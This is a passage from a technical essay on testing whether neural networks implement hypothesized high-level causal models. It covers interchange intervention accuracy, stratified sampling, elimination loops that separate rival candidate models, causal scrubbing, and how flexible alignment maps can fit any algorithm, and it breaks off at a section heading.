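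Without a known graph, a covering array guarantees much less than a covering intervention set. According to the NASA slides, testing all combinations of t variables gives strong assurance if no fault depends on more than t of them. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, base the method on the observation that most software faults involve only a few parameters. It is an open question whether the same is true of mismatches between networks and high-level models. A network that departs from the high-level model only when all ten variables are 1 would pass the six tests above, since none of them sets all ten to 1.

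### What a neural network would have to provide

The guarantee from a known graph needs more than an alignment map and a high IIA.

First, the network must share the high-level model's graph. This condition is usually part of the claim being tested. The first conjunction network violates it because H1, which represents a copy of the first input, also depends slightly on the second.

The researcher must also be able to read each variable's value inside the network. IIA compares only outputs, so it can miss a faulty rule. Suppose the output is true only if ten variables are all true, and the network computes one of them wrongly at a single parent setting. A researcher who can read that variable sees the error as soon as a test uses that setting. In the output, the error appears only if the other nine variables are true, which happens one time in 512 if each is true or false at random. Setting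 the other nine to true would expose the error, but only a researcher who suspected this rule would know to do that.

Unaligned activations cause another problem because they can act as a hidden common cause of the whole model. They depend on the base input and may affect many of the aligned variables. If they link all 100 variables into one group, the bound on the number of interventions becomes extremely large.

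Acharya and colleagues' test for a stated model assumes that the graph is fully known, although their comparison of two unknown models also works when the shared graph is unknown. They leave a tolerant version of the test as an open problem, so a network whose internal values only approximately match the high-level model could fail even if the differences don't matter.

### One value, many activations

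Covering interventions and covering arrays both assume that "set V1 to true" is a single action. In a network, many activations can represent "true", and they may not all have the same effect.

The first conjunction network has two values of H1 that mean true (0.50 and 0.45) and two such values of H2 (0.55 and 0.50). Setting both variables to true can therefore mean four different things:

| H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 | Output |
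|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, from (T,T) | 0.55, from (T,T) | 0.05 | true |
| 0.50, from (T,T) | 0.50, from (F,T) | 0 | false |
| 0.45, from (T,F) | 0.55, from (T,T) | 0 | false |
| 0.45, from (T,F) | 0.50, from (F,T) | −0.05 | false |

A researcher could cover all four combinations of V1 and V2 with four tests, each using activations from the ordinary run on the matching input. All four tests would agree with the high-level model, even though three of the four ways to make both variables true give the wrong output. Reading the internal values as "true" or "false" would not reveal the problem either, because H1 and H2 always translate to the correct value.

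In a language model, almost every prompt produces slightly different activations. If a thousand source prompts split evenly between the two values of each variable, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to set two variables to true. Testing all of them would still cover only the activations those prompts produce.

### Stratified sampling

Since one test per combination isn't enough, a researcher can test a random sample of interventions within each. This method, stratified sampling, divides the interventions into groups, called strata, before testing begins and draws a separate sample from each. With three binary variables, for example, the base and the source each have eight possible combinations of values, which makes 64 strata.

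Suppose the researcher wants to certify a disagreement rate below ε = 1% in each stratum separately, with at most a 5% chance that any of the certificates is false. The Bonferroni correction for 64 strata gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(64/0.05)}{-\ln(0.99)} \approx 711.9$$

so each stratum needs 712 tests without a failure, or 45,568 in all. A single certificate for all 64 strata costs less. If the researcher withholds it after any failure, a false certificate requires at least one bad stratum to pass all of its tests. With 299 tests per stratum, the chance of that is at most 5%. The total is then 19,136 tests.

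Either figure is far above the 299 tests that rule out an average disagreement rate of 1%. The extra tests protect against failures concentrated in rare strata. If a stratum makes up one in 10,000 interventions and always fails, 299 random tests have a 97% chance of missing it, while a stratified sample reveals the failure on the first test in that stratum.

The strata must separate cases that behave differently. For the first conjunction network, grouping single-variable swaps by the correct output puts all six failures in one stratum.

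Stratifying the tests can also make a result depend less on the chosen intervention distribution. In Asiaee's tests, for example, the swap probability largely decided whether the reductions passed. Grouping tests by how many units they swap would give an accuracy for each number of swaps. The swap probability affects only how often each number occurs, so a weighted average of these accuracies gives the IIA at any swap probability.

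In the conjunction network, for example, only swaps of exactly one variable can fail, and 18.75% of them do. A mask swaps exactly one variable 18% of the time at p = 0.1 and 50% of the time at p = 0.5, which gives disagreement rates of 3.4% and 9.4%.

### Coverage of neurons' on/off states

Work on covering combinations of a network's internal states comes mainly from software testing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, treated each neuron as on if its output was above zero and off otherwise. They counted a pair of neurons in the same layer as fully covered when the tests had produced all four on/off combinations.

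They studied two small digit classifiers, with three and five hidden layers, and looked for slight changes to an image that would alter the predicted digit. They first tried 10,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images, which altered the prediction for 266 of them in at least one network. From the other 734, they drew 50 images for a guided search, which used a solver to find small changes that would produce on/off combinations not yet covered. The guided-search figures in the table are for the first three hidden layers.

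| | Three-layer network | Five-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs fully covered by 10,000 random tests | 2.28% | 1.18% |
| Pairs fully covered by guided tests | 93.62% | 97.15% |
| Guided tests, average per image | 8,032 | 13,129 |
| Guided tests that changed the prediction | 9.91% | 8.84% |

The guided tests found a changed prediction for all 50 images in both networks. But Ma and colleagues had chosen these images from those on which random testing had found no changed prediction, so random testing was certain to score zero. The solver is also a much stronger search method than random noise, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the coverage target.

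The guided tests changed the images and could not set neurons directly. If a researcher could set neurons freely, ten tests would cover every pair in a layer of 64. But many of those settings might never occur on a real input, so failures on them would be weak evidence about the network's normal behavior.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) comes closer to checking rules by proposing to cover value combinations in groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) warns that methods based on neuron coverage easily lead to a combinatorial explosion, and describes combinatorial sampling as a promising but still limited remedy.

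Recording only whether a neuron is on or off also misses differences like the one between 0.45 and 0.50 in the conjunction network. Some later criteria are finer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes TensorFuzz, which clusters a layer's outputs by distance and counts how many clusters the tests reach. Such clusters could serve as strata for interchange interventions. But all of these measures describe which internal states the tests have reached, and none compares the network with a high-level model.

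### Groups found after testing

*Bucketing the Good Apples* comes closest to a stratified IIA, but its method finds the groups from the test results instead of fixing them beforehand. In one task, the language model Gemma-2-2B reads ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and answers a question about one of them. The high-level model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement. Swaps work in both directions for only 24% of input pairs.

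The group in which swaps work consists mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one. Classifiers trained to predict an input's group were then used to select new inputs on which swaps should work. Selecting by position alone gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting by features from a sparse autoencoder gave 98%. These results are better evidence than the high agreement in the original group, which was partly guaranteed because the search for groups looks for inputs whose swaps agree.

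In a second task, about the languages spoken in different cities, the alignment had an IIA of 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The 98% is weak support for the alignment because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so activations with no information about language would also pass. Stratifying by the languages of both base and source would separate these easy cases from the swaps that should change the answer.

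No published study appears to have sampled interchange interventions from strata fixed in advance. For the ten-statement task, pairing each position in the base with each position in the source would give 100 strata. Certifying a disagreement rate below 1% in each, with δ = 0.05 overall, would take 757 tests per stratum, or 75,700 in all. Most strata that involve the middle positions would probably fail within the first few tests, so the actual number of tests would be much lower.

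## Choosing interventions that separate rival models

Random and stratified tests check one high-level model at a time. A researcher with several candidate models can instead run interventions on which the candidates predict different outputs, so that every result rules out at least one of them. Khanzadeh and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure called interventional separation selection. It can certify agreement on hundreds of interventions after running a dozen or so, if one of the candidates is correct.

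### The elimination loop

The procedure starts from one observed input, such as an image, and a list of candidate models that all fit the data so far. Each intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from the observed input. In the simplest case, the cost is the number of variables it changes. The researcher sets a cost limit R, called the radius, and then repeats four steps:

1. Keep every candidate that fits all the results so far. This set is the version space.
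2. Look for an intervention of cost at most R on which two surviving candidates predict different outputs. If there is none, stop.
3. Run that intervention on the network. If there are several, the default is the cheapest.
4. Discard every candidate that predicted a different output from the one the network gave.

Suppose the correct model is on the list at the start. It predicts every answer correctly, so step 4 never discards it. When the loop stops, the correct model is still on the list, and no intervention within the radius separates any two models on it. Every remaining model therefore matches the network on every intervention within the radius, including those nobody ran.

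This argument has no probability of error, so δ is zero, and it holds whichever separating interventions the researcher chooses. Each intervention removes at least one candidate, so a list of N candidates takes at most N − 1 interventions. If the loop discards the whole list, the correct model was not on it.

If the data are noisy, a few wrong readings could exclude the correct model from the initial list, so Khanzadeh and colleagues also keep candidates that fit slightly worse than the best one. They set the margin so that the correct model stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. The final certificate is then wrong with probability at most δ.

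### A worked example

Suppose a network receives a handwritten digit that is large (5 or more) or small, in red or green ink. In ordinary data, large digits are always red and small ones always green. One internal unit, the "percept", is 1 for large red digits and 0 for small green ones. Four rules fit these observations:

| The percept reads | Small green | Small red | Large green | Large red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
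| size | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| color | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both (large and red) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| either (large or red) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The observed digit is large and red, and the network outputs the percept (1). If the researcher changes the ink to green, "size" and "either" predict 1, while the other two rules predict 0. If the network outputs 1, the researcher then replaces the original digit with a small red one, for which "size" predicts 0 and "either" predicts 1. If the network now outputs 0, only "size" is left. Changing both size and color would not help separate the rules, because all four predict 0 for a small green digit.

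Khanzadeh and colleagues use a version with three digits. The first is a pointer, which selects the left digit if its percept is 0 and the right digit if its percept is 1. The network outputs the percept of the selected digit. Each digit can follow any of the four rules, so there are 4³ = 64 candidates.

One example image has a large red pointer, a small green left digit and a large red right digit. The pointer selects the right digit, and the output is 1. With R = 2, there are 21 ways to change one or two of the six sizes and colors.

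The first two single edits recolor the pointer and replace it. If either edit turns the pointer's percept to 0, the network switches to the left digit and outputs 0. The next two edits make the same changes to the right digit, which affect the output directly. The results of these four edits reduce the 64 candidates to four, which differ only in how they read the left digit.

The next step depends on the pointer. If it reads size, replacing it with a small digit makes the left digit visible, and a second edit can then test that digit. Two such interventions leave a single candidate, bringing the total to six interventions with a combined cost of 8.

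If the pointer's rule is "either", only a small green pointer selects the left digit. Editing the left digit as well would bring the total to 3, above the limit. The loop therefore stops with four models left. They differ on how the network reads the left digit, but they predict the same output for all 21 interventions, and the certificate covers only those outputs.

### What ordinary data cannot settle

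More ordinary data would not have helped in this example, because small red digits and large green ones never occur. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general limit. Let d(P, P′) be the share of admissible interventions within the radius on which models P and P′ give different answers, and let V₀ be the set of models that fit the data. Whatever model P̂ a learner reports from observation alone,

$$\max_{P^* \in V_0} \mathbb{E}\, d(\hat P, P^*) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{P, P' \in V_0} d(P, P')$$

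where P* is the true model.

The proof takes two models that both fit the data. The learner receives the same data whichever model is true, so it outputs the same P̂. By the triangle inequality, d(P̂, P) + d(P̂, P′) is at least d(P, P′), so at least one of the two errors is at least d(P, P′)/2. This bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, and only data that contain the missing combinations can lower it.

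In the one-digit example, "size" and "color" disagree on both single edits, so the bound is 1/2. A learner that reports "size" is wrong on both edits if "color" is correct, while a learner that reports "either" is wrong on one edit whichever of the two models is correct.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained ordinary image classifiers on a version of the three-digit task in which the ink varies continuously from green to red. They then edited one digit at a time and compared the classifiers' answers with labels based on size.

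| Share of digits with random ink | Error on ordinary test images | Error on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

These figures are for 60,000 training images. With no random ink, the error on edited images was 26.4% at 300 training images and did not improve with more. Labeling by color and labeling by size would give different results on 26.6% of the edits, so these classifiers had almost certainly learned to classify by color.

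### The minimum number of interventions

Candidates that agree on every intervention within the radius form one class, and no procedure limited to that radius can tell them apart. If there are C classes and every answer is yes or no, some class needs at least

$$\lceil \log_2 C \rceil$$

interventions, however cleverly the researcher chooses them.

To see why, write down the string of answers that the procedure receives for each class before it stops. No string can be the beginning of another. If it were, the procedure would stop at the same point and issue the same certificate for two classes that disagree. Strings with this property satisfy Kraft's inequality,

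$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} 2^{-T_i} \le 1$$

where Tᵢ is the number of interventions for class i. If every Tᵢ were below log₂ C, every term would exceed 1/C and the sum would exceed 1.

The three-digit example has 52 classes at R = 2. All 16 combinations of left and right rules are distinguishable under three of the pointer's rules, but only the four rules for the right digit are distinguishable under "either", so the total is 3 × 16 + 4 = 52. The minimum number of interventions is therefore ⌈log₂ 52⌉ = 6, which the loop achieves.

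Reaching the minimum number of interventions requires interventions that split the remaining candidate models roughly in half. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyzes the rule of always choosing the most even split, and notes that an even split may not exist. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) shows that a similar elimination procedure takes at most ⌈ln N / ln(1/s)⌉ rounds for N candidates if some experiment always reduces the list to a fraction s or less of its current size. Without such experiments, the procedure may need almost N − 1 rounds.

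In the worst case, the list contains one main model and, for each of K interventions, a rival that differs from it on that intervention alone. If the main model is correct, each test removes one rival, so the loop has to run all K interventions. For a task with 10⁸ pairs of inputs, a list that allows for a failure on any single pair would require 10⁸ tests. The loop can therefore finish in a logarithmic number of tests only because the list leaves out most conceivable networks.

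Measuring more variables in each experiment can reduce the number of experiments needed. Eslami's example has four variables in a chain and eight candidates for the directions of the arrows between them. Choosing experiments by how much the candidates disagreed about the result identified the right one in 1.50 rounds on average, compared with 2.24 for random choice. Both averages are below log₂ 8 = 3, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to separate eight candidates, because each experiment measured all the variables. A researcher who can read several high-level variables inside a network after each intervention can likewise need fewer interventions.

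Noise, by contrast, increases the number of runs needed. A network normally gives the same output for the same activations, but an instruction such as "replace this digit with a small one" allows many different images, which may give different outputs. In the version with red and green ink, Khanzadeh and colleagues ran each replacement with five different digits and took the majority answer. Nowak calculates how many repetitions are enough when errors are independent. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, 30 repetitions per step, or 180 runs in total, is enough for a six-step search with a 5% overall error probability.

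### The search for a separating intervention

Step 2 of the loop can be computationally hard. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given cost is NP-complete, even if every variable is binary and has at most two parents.

Part of the proof uses two models. One computes a logical formula from its inputs, and the other is identical except that it always outputs 0. Setting the inputs separates the models exactly when the chosen values make the formula true. A method that could always find a separating intervention quickly could therefore also quickly solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem.

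The difficulty disappears if an intervention may change only a few variables, because a computer can try every possibility. With 100 binary variables, only 166,750 interventions flip one, two or three of them. The search runs on the candidate models, so it takes computing time but no extra interventions on the network.

When the list of candidates is long or infinite, the program must check them all without listing them. Checking a sample is not enough, since the omitted candidates might still predict different outputs. Khanzadeh and colleagues describe the surviving candidates with a set of inequalities and use integer programming to find the largest and smallest output that any of them predicts for each intervention. In their main experiment, each run solved an average of 223 integer programs in about 0.3 seconds.

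### The colored-digit audit

That experiment uses continuous ink colors, from a hue of 0 (green) to 1 (red). In ordinary images, large digits have hues above 0.75 and small ones below 0.25. Each digit has its own small network, ending in a single unit whose value is between −1 and 1. A router passes on the right digit's value if the pointer's unit is above zero, and the left digit's value otherwise. The final output is a probability that the selected digit is large.

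A candidate model specifies the value each unit takes for each size and hue, a total of 72 numbers per image. The researchers recorded 3,000 ordinary images for each network. These records fixed three of the 72 numbers and left the other 69 free or only partly constrained, so infinitely many candidates remained.

Changing a digit's hue counts as the size of the hue change, and replacing a digit with one of the other size counts as 1. The loop stops when no admissible intervention can make two of the remaining models differ by more than 0.05 in output probability. The remaining models then agree with the network to within 0.05.

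Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each:

- They trained nine on the task, in three groups in which each digit's hue matched its size with probability 100%, 90% or 50% and was otherwise random.
- They trained six to read a known mixture of size and hue.
- They built three "bypass" networks that no candidate describes correctly once the interventions include setting internal units.

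The table covers the first 15 networks, with R = 0.5 and edits to the image only.

| Networks | Images where the truth is on the list | Interventions per image | Total cost | Total cost, random separating interventions | Total cost, random probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue matches size, 100% | 100% | 7.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 34.4 |
| Hue matches size, 90% | 93% | 13.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 43.1 |
| Hue matches size, 50% | 97% | 21.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 38.0 |
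| Known mixture | 95% | 13.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 27.1 |
| All 15 | 96% | 13.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 33.9 |

Random probing picks any admissible intervention at random and uses the same stopping test. Running only interventions on which the surviving models disagree accounts for most of the reduction in effort, from 33.9 to 5.3. Choosing the least demanding of these reduces it further, to 4.0.

An average image had 212 admissible interventions at this radius, so the loop ran about 6% of them. At R = 1, it ran 37.6 out of 757. Running all 757 is also easy for networks this small, and the researchers did so to check their certificates. The method is more useful when there are too many interventions to run them all.

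The correct model was on the list for 144 of the 150 images. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried each image with two kinds of intervention, two radii and three selection rules, and all 1,728 runs on those 144 images ended with a correct certificate. A theorem guarantees this outcome, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. For the other six images, the recorded data had wrongly ruled out the correct model, and 12% of the certificates were void because a surviving model disagreed with the network somewhere within the radius.

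The version with only red and green ink gave similar results on 40 networks with 50 images each. At R = 2, image edits certified every image with at most six interventions. Their average cost was 8.6, compared with 25.9 for random probing and 15.1 for the best set that a greedy method chose in advance. A larger task with two pointers and 4,096 candidates took about log₂ 4,096 = 12 interventions at R = 3.

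Each certificate covers changes to a single image. To claim that a high-level model matches in this way on 99% of images, a researcher would need to sample images too. The zero-failure rule requires 299 images, or about 4,100 interventions at 13.6 per image, and the correct model would have to be on the list for every image.

### When every candidate is wrong

In the bypass networks, the pointer's unit responds to the pointer's hue, but the router never uses that unit and instead gets the hue from a separate encoder. The unit and the router agree on every ordinary image, so the candidates fit the recorded data perfectly.

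If the researcher only edits images, the certificates are correct, because the candidates include a router that responds to hue. Problems arise with "white-box" interventions, which also set the pointer's unit directly. In every candidate, changing this unit can redirect the output, but in the real network it has no effect.

The earlier example image shows how the loop goes wrong. In the version with red and green ink, the first four edits suggest that the pointer and the right digit both read color. To reach the left digit, the loop then flips the pointer's unit and recolors the left digit. The flip has no effect on the network, which still outputs 1 from the right digit. In the candidate models, however, this 1 comes from the left digit, so the only ones that survive are those in which a small red left digit gives 1. Replacing the left digit with a large green one produces the same mistake.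 The loop then certifies that the left digit follows the "either" rule, although neither answer depended on that digit.

Flipping only the pointer's unit would have exposed the problem. Every surviving model predicts that the output changes to 0, but the network still outputs 1. The loop never runs this intervention because all the surviving models make the same prediction for it.

In the continuous experiment, 97% of white-box runs on bypass networks ended with a void certificate at R = 1, and 37% did at R = 0.5. Twenty random validation interventions, run after the loop had stopped, refuted 69% of the void certificates at R = 1. Random probing refuted every candidate on the list during the search in 97% of runs, because it also tests interventions on which the candidates agree. But when the list contains the true model, random probing in the same white-box setting needs about 48 times as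 many interventions as the loop.

Similar bypasses occur in concept-based models, which first predict human-labeled concepts and then use them to answer. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), side channels around the concepts let information reach the answer directly, and accurate concept predictions do not prove that the model relies on them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that scored higher for representing their concepts cleanly also responded more strongly when researchers corrected or corrupted those concepts. The paper treats this as consistent with less bypassing, but not as a direct measure of it.

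A researcher who suspects a bypass can add, for each of the 64 candidates in the example, a version in which the output ignores the pointer's unit. The surviving candidates would then predict different results for flipping that unit, so the loop would test it. Doubling the list adds only about one intervention in the best case. This works only for failures that someone has thought of, so it doesn't replace random validation.

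### What validation costs

Suppose the survivors are wrong on a share ρ of the admissible interventions. As with the zero-failure rule, m independent random tests all miss the problem with probability (1 − ρ)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ρm). To keep that chance at or below β, it is enough to run

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

tests. If ρ is 1% and β is 5%, that is about 300 tests, many times more than the 13.6 interventions behind an average certificate.

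If every void certificate were wrong on the same share ρ of interventions, detecting 69% of them with 20 tests would imply that ρ is about 5.7%, and detecting 95% would take a little over 50 tests. In practice, some are wrong on fewer interventions than others and would need more tests.

A random sample of tests with no disagreements supports a claim about the disagreement rate, even if every candidate model on the list is wrong. If the surviving candidates make the same prediction for each intervention and 299 fresh random tests confirm those predictions, the tests rule out a disagreement rate of 1% or more at δ = 0.05. If the list contains the true model, the agreement is also exact. Khanzadeh and colleagues write that validation "certifies nothing", which is true of exact agreement because the sample cannot show that the list contains the true model.

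The validation tests have to be random because the loop's own choices depend on the candidates. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, describe the same problem in experimental design, where a statistical model is used to select the data expected to be most informative. If the model is wrong, its errors affect both which data are collected and how they are interpreted. Their bound on prediction error grows with the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in use and how often the design selects it. The elimination loop never selects an intervention on which all survivors agree, so a bound of this kind gives no guarantee for those interventions. Steering validation toward suspected failures may find a contradiction sooner, but a clean result would then need reweighting before it could be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

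### Networks without one known unit per digit

The audited networks have an unusually convenient structure. Each digit has its own encoder that ends in one known unit, so the researchers know the alignment map from the start, and they also know which variables depend on which others. The integer programs need outputs that depend on the unknown numbers in a simple, mostly linear way. They also need a finite set of interventions, which is why the hues lie on a grid.

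A language model usually spreads a variable over many activations, so a researcher would first have to learn an alignment map, and an error in that map could leave every candidate wrong. The researcher could instead treat each combination of model and alignment as a separate candidate. Even with the 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidate alignments in BERT, about 188 yes-or-no interventions would be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But finding those interventions would mean reasoning about all the candidates at once, and the true representation might lie along directions that no choice of individual activations captures.

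It is also unclear which algorithms belong on the list. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that there is no systematic method for choosing them. Even for XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, they count 56 formulas that use AND, OR and negation within three layers. If the listed algorithms fail, their failures may suggest better candidates. In a toy logic task, *Bucketing the Good Apples* recovered a high-level model from scratch by repeatedly separating the inputs on which the current model worked from those on which it failed.

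Researchers can still design interventions that separate rival models when the list of rivals is short. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) considers three accounts of how a language model recalls which items belong together. The model might store the position of the relevant pair, the name in the question, or the answer itself. Suppose the source prompt asks what Bob has, and Bob's pair is second and contains jam. In the base prompt, Bob has ale, Sue has tea, Ann has jam and Tom has milk, in that order, and the question is about Tom. If researchers replace the stored variable in the base run with the one from the source run, the three accounts predict tea, ale and jam respectively. The answer "milk" would mean that the swap had no effect, which would count against all three. If a network combines these mechanisms, as the paper's title suggests, a list of single-mechanism accounts will not include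 the correct model.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* compares two explanations of how Llama answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model might compute the month directly, using arithmetic that wraps around after 12, or it might first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both explanations predict the same answers to ordinary questions.

To separate them, the study copied the activations that represent the result from month prompts into plain addition prompts. Sums of 9 and 21 both mean September, so under the first explanation their activations should have the same effect, but they produced different numbers, which contradicts it. The second explanation predicted the output in just over 60% of cases, even when an answer that was too high by exactly 100 counted as correct. A strict elimination loop would therefore have discarded both. Ordinary addition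 is clearly the better explanation, but a certificate would require a candidate that also predicts the remaining cases.

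## What a perfect agreement rate leaves open

Running every possible interchange intervention eliminates sampling error. But even if a high-level model agrees with the network on all of them, it can contain steps that the network never carries out. With a flexible enough alignment map, it can also reach 100% agreement with a network whose weights are random.

### Variables that never affect the output

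IIA compares only outputs. Suppose a network outputs "false" on every input and after every swap. A high-level model that computes the parity of its inputs, ignores the result and outputs "false" agrees with this network on every intervention, whichever activations the researcher aligns with the parity. So does a model that computes a hundred invented variables, ignores them all and outputs "false".

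Deleting every high-level variable that never changes the high-level output solves this case, but other errors survive if the researcher swaps only one variable at a time. Suppose a network computes "x1 and x2" five times and outputs the majority vote. The researcher proposes that two of the five activations hold x1, two hold x2 and one holds "x1 and x2", and that the output is true if at least four of the five are true. The network and the high-level model agree on all 80 single-variable swaps, because both always give the same answer as they would for the base input alone. In the network, four of the five votes still come from the base input. In the high-level model, at least four variables are true after the swap if x1 and x2 are both true in the base input, and at most three are true otherwise.

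When both supposed copies of x1 are swapped at once, the network and the high-level model disagree on four of the 16 ordered pairs. For example, with base (F,T) and source (T,T), the network has three false votes and two true ones, so it outputs false, while the high-level model counts four true variables and outputs true.

Another remedy, called locally consistent abstraction, is to translate the activations into high-level values and check each step of the computation separately. This check rejects the proposal about the five votes, because the activations that supposedly hold x1 have the same value on (T,F) and (F,F). But if a network computes an answer twice and averages the two copies, a high-level model with only one copy still passes the check at every step on ordinary runs, because the average equals either copy. An interchange intervention on one copy would reveal the other.

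### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, a related test, replaces activations only with values from inputs on which the corresponding high-level variable is the same. If the description is right, these swaps remove only irrelevant information, and the network should perform as well as before.

For the first conjunction network, scrubbing on the base (T,T) takes H1 from any input whose first value is true and H2 from any input whose second value is true. Only one of the four combinations still gives the correct "true". On the other three bases, all four give the correct "false". The scrubbed network is right in 13 of 16 cases, or 81.25%, which happens to equal its IIA.

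The two tests can also produce different results. Suppose a researcher proposes that H1 and H2 each record the whole input and that some rule combines the two records. Scrubbing can then swap in only activations from the same input, which changes nothing, so the proposal passes whatever the rule is. Interchange interventions combine records of different inputs, so they test the rule.

Causal scrubbing usually compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. But it is stricter in one respect, because when a component affects the output along several paths, scrubbing can give each path a value from a different input, which ordinary swaps cannot do. The number of paths, and therefore the computing time, can grow exponentially with the size of the high-level model.

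### Two descriptions of the same network

The first conjunction network scores 81.25% when H1 stands for the first input and H2 for the second. The same network scores 100% under a second description, in which H1 and H2 both stand for "x1 and x2" and the output is true if both are true. The network outputs true only if H1 is 0.50 and H2 is 0.55, and each of these values occurs only on the input (T,T). The second description therefore agrees with the network on all 32 single-variable swaps and all 64 double swaps. It also passes causal scrubbing.

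Yet the new description explains less than the one that failed. It omits the fact that H1 responds nine times as strongly to the first input as to the second. Each of its variables already contains the answer, so it doesn't explain how the network combines the two inputs.

Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. They tried every group of neurons as a possible location for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each at several locations. More interventions of the same type could not distinguish the candidates, because each had already passed all of its own tests.

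### Activations that no input produces

An interchange intervention can only insert activations that the network computes on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* states exactly what this leaves out. Let S be a set of high-level variables, G the activations aligned with them, and a any values for those activations. In simplified notation, the stronger relation, constructive abstraction, requires

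$$\tau\big(N(b;\; G \leftarrow a)\big) = A\big(\tau(b);\; S \leftarrow \tau(a)\big)$$

for every input b, every set S and every a. Here τ translates network values into high-level ones, and the comparison covers all the high-level variables that the model computes as well as its final output. As *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* shows, interchange abstraction is the same condition with a restricted choice of a. The researcher may divide S into groups and use a different source for each, but every group's activations must come from a run on some input.

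In the conjunction network, interchange interventions reach only 16 combinations of H1 and H2. The description that scores 100% on them cannot hold for all values, however the activations are translated into "true" and "false". The network outputs true whenever H1 + H2 is above 1. It outputs true when H1 is 0.6 and H2 is 0.5, so 0.5 must mean "true" for H2. It also outputs true when H1 is 0.4 and H2 is 0.7, so 0.4 must mean "true" for H1. The description then predicts true when H1 is 0.4 and H2 is 0.5, but their sum is 0.9 and the network outputs false.

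This gap matters little for describing ordinary runs but more for steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, often to values that no input produces. Even swaps can create unusual combinations of values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far activations after a swap lie from natural ones. In a regression over 30 trained alignments, this distance accounted for about 73% of the variation in IIA. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that IIA partly depends on how unnatural the swapped activations are.

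The choice of inputs also limits what perfect agreement can establish, as with the digits whose color always matched their size. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in a translation model that might represent "doctor" or "male", tested on data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. Its definition of abstraction lets the researcher choose how to carry out each high-level intervention in the system, so a model that names the wrong input as the cause can pass. A commenter suggested adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the model. The author replied that this would make the model's predictions correct,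 but the model would still name the wrong cause. Fixing the alignment map beforehand helps, because swapping the irrelevant input alone would not change the output.

### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, provided that they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with such maps any algorithm matches any network perfectly on interchange interventions, if five conditions hold:

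- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to give each high-level variable its own place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

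None of these conditions requires the network to compute the algorithm's intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues also prove that randomly initialized transformers almost surely satisfy the second condition if their weights and activations are unrounded real numbers.

The conjunction network is small enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network first checks whether its inputs are equal (V1) and then outputs true if V1 and the first input are both true. This algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, though nothing in the weights suggests such a check. The researcher can build a perfect alignment map for it as follows:

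1. Number the inputs (T,T), (T,F), (F,T) and (F,F) from 1 to 4. Map the activations of input 1 to the new coordinates (1,1), those of input 2 to (2,2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for V1 and leave the second unaligned. With base (T,F) and source (F,F), a swap turns (2,2) into (4,2), which no ordinary run produces.
3. Work out the answer the algorithm gives for this swap. The source makes V1 true, and the base's first input is true, so the answer is "true".
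4. Define the inverse map so that (4,2) becomes H1 = 0.6 and H2 = 0.6. The network adds these, gets more than 1, and outputs true.

There are 12 such mixed pairs. Three need activations that give "true" and nine need activations that give "false". The network has infinitely many of both, so each pair can have its own activation and the map stays invertible. The resulting IIA is 100%.

The general proof allows infinitely many inputs, but they can still be listed, as can the mixed combinations that swaps produce. The activation vectors that lead to any given output are too numerous to list, so there are always enough for the map to use. In effect, the map looks up the algorithm's answer and then selects activations that make the network output it.

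With such a map, a sampling guarantee would still hold, but only for the network and the map combined. The map may have done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

### High scores from random networks

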